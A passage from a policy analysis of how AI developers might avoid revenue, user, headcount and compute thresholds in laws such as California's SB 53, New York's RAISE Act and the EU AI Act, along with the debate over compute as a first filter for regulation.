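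Accounting offers easier ways to stay below a revenue threshold. The law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so moving a large contract from December to January could postpone the duties by a year. A lab that sells through a cloud company might be able to record only its own share of each sale. However, start-ups usually want to show investors high revenue, which discourages understatement, whereas French employers had no such reason to report their full headcount.

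Revenue's main weakness as a yardstick is that it is a poor indicator of risk. A start-up could spend $400 million training a model above 10^26 FLOP before it has anything to sell. It would have been a large developer under the $100 million spending test in New York's original RAISE Act, but it would have only the lighter duties under the revenue test that replaced that one.

Illinois uses the same $500 million threshold, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). A lab that stays below it avoids the heavier tier in all three states, so staying below is more valuable than it would be if only one state used the threshold.

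### Users and staff

The number of users is a sensible yardstick if the worry is that much of the economy depends on one model. The EU already considers it when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, and 10,000 registered business users is one of its markers.

A company is unlikely to turn customers away to stay below a threshold based on user numbers, but it can dispute who counts as a user, as Zalando did. One reseller's account may represent thousands of businesses. The developer of a downloadable model often doesn't know how many people use it, and a model that a lab uses only internally has no outside users. User numbers are also known only after release, too late for regulators to require precautions during training.

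Headcount became more important in AI law in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amendment to the AI Act as Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July and in force three days later. It extends several benefits for small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps". ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), a trade group's guide, describes these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover. They get:

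- simplified technical documentation, which the bodies that assess high-risk systems have to accept
- more proportionate quality-management requirements, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)
- capped fines, and wider access to supervised test environments and real-world trials, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*

The documentation and quality-management relief matters to companies that make high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. It doesn't change the compute thresholds, but the studies of French firms apply directly to these companies, because the rules get stricter when a firm's headcount passes a set number.

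The cap on fines could be the biggest jump. The AI Act already caps fines for small and medium-sized firms at the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, while larger firms face the higher of the two. If the cap works the same way for small mid-caps, a firm with €149 million in turnover would face at most about €4.5 million for a breach that carries a maximum of 3% or €15 million. At €151 million, it would face up to €15 million. Few firms will pay the maximum, so the expected cost of crossing is much smaller.

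The French evidence suggests checking whether firms near 750 employees report their headcount accurately. Any cluster may be hard to see, because far fewer firms are that size than have 50 employees, and only some of those larger firms sell high-risk AI. Headcount is also a poor guide to which AI developers matter most. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may all look fairly small by that measure.

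### Both conditions or either?

Many rules combine two thresholds. If a law applies only to developers above both, a developer can escape it by getting below whichever is easier. If the law applies to developers above either one, the developer has to get below both.

Suppose compliance costs $10 million. As in the earlier example, a lab wants 1.5 times the cutoff amount of compute, and stopping at the cutoff would cost it $8 million. Getting below a revenue threshold would cost it $5 million.

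| The lab would otherwise be above | If the law requires both | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both thresholds | Cuts revenue for $5 million and escapes | Would need $13 million to escape, so it complies |
| Only the compute threshold | Not covered | Cuts compute for $8 million and escapes |
| Only the revenue threshold | Not covered | Cuts revenue for $5 million and escapes |

An "either" rule is harder to avoid for a lab that is well above both thresholds, but it also gives a reason to trim to some labs that an "and" rule would not have covered. It covers more developers, too. A law that applied to anyone with 10^26 FLOP or $500 million in revenue would include a large supermarket chain that had trained a small model to predict demand.

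The 2022 chip export rule applied only to chips that met both of two conditions, so Nvidia escaped it just by slowing the links between its chips. The 2023 rule applied to chips that met either of two conditions, and to escape it Nvidia had to give up most of the H100's processing power.

SB 53's heavier tier applies only to developers above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, but this probably doesn't help the biggest companies avoid it. A company with tens of billions in revenue can't get below $500 million, so it would have to keep its models under the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Even that may not work for a company that has already trained a larger model, because the law defines a frontier developer as one that "has trained" a model above the threshold. On that wording, the company remains a frontier developer even if its next model is smaller, and avoids only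 the duties attached to the new model.

The EU's relief for small mid-caps works the other way round. A firm has to be below both the staff and turnover limits to qualify, so it loses the relief if it crosses either one.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests a rule that would cover models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and also models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if later training lets them benefit from a lot of computation when they answer. A lab that cut a reasoning model's pre-training from 1.1 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP would still be covered unless it also gave up the reasoning training, which few labs would do. The rule would need to define that training clearly, or disputes would shift to what counts as reasoning training.

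### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay, arguing that compute is a poor guide to capability and that capability is a poor guide to risk. She headed Cohere's research arm at the time, and Cohere drew on the essay for its policy paper. Cohere notes that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. This comparison somewhat overstates the case, because compute also depends on the amount of training data, and the smaller model trained on much more text. On the link between capability and risk, Cohere compares compute to wattage, which doesn't show whether the electricity is powering a refrigerator or flowing through a loose live wire.

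Cohere also predicted gaming. Developers could hold down training compute and improve their models in other ways. They could also limit the kind of training data that would put a model in a stricter category. For example, Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general threshold.

Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as a first filter, after which better tests decide which models need stricter rules. They accept that Hooker raises some relevant problems but think the essay misdescribes the laws that use compute.

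The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy. Cohere says compute thresholds aren't entirely without merit, thinks better standards could fix the counting problems, and recommends other measures to complement compute. They disagree mostly about how much harm a crude filter does.

For bunching, the important weakness of a second test is that it can exempt a harmless model above the threshold but doesn't apply to a dangerous one below it. The threshold therefore has to be low enough that models just under it don't matter much, and crossing it should be cheap. In the earlier worked example, if a $100,000 screening test replaced the $2 million cost, only labs wanting up to 1.05 times the threshold would stop there, down from 1.22 times.

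Heim and Koessler defend a better system than the one current laws create. The EU's full duties begin as soon as a model crosses the threshold, and SB 53 has no follow-up test of capability.

Reasoning models have strengthened Hooker's argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan think OpenAI's o1-mini was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold, though it beat many frontier models at coding and maths. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing rules still ignore the computation a model uses to answer, which can replace much of its training compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulation was easier when progress came mainly from larger pre-training runs, because these needed vast amounts of chips and energy and brought fairly predictable gains.

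But extra computation at the answering stage also helps models above the threshold. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) note in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on that draft, that when two models use the same amount of this computation, the one with more training compute tends to do better. Extra computation can also help a weak model only so much. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a GPT-4-level model is unlikely to be able to make good use of 100,000 times more computation per answer without substantial new research.

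Arnold and Bernardo consider compute hard to circumvent, with distilled and derivative models as the main exception. That exception is large because so many labs now distill their models. Arnold and Bernardo recommend following the compute filter with capability tests and updating both regularly, but warn that legislators often make no provision for updates. SB 1047's final draft adjusted only for inflation.

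Most recent work takes a similar position. *Beyond Training* still supports using compute as an initial screen. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI policy, cites Hooker as well as Heim and Koessler, and calls compute tiers promising if other measures supplement them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that compute should never be the only test and works best, if at all, as a cheap first filter. The report received more than 60 responses, and even those in favor of compute thresholds acknowledged significant flaws.

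A filter helps only if someone has time to do the closer tests. The median forecast by Kumar and Manning implies about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028. If outside evaluators spent as long on each model as The Future Society assumed a developer would, the work would require about 80 of them full-time, more than twice the staff of the EU unit that enforces the rules.
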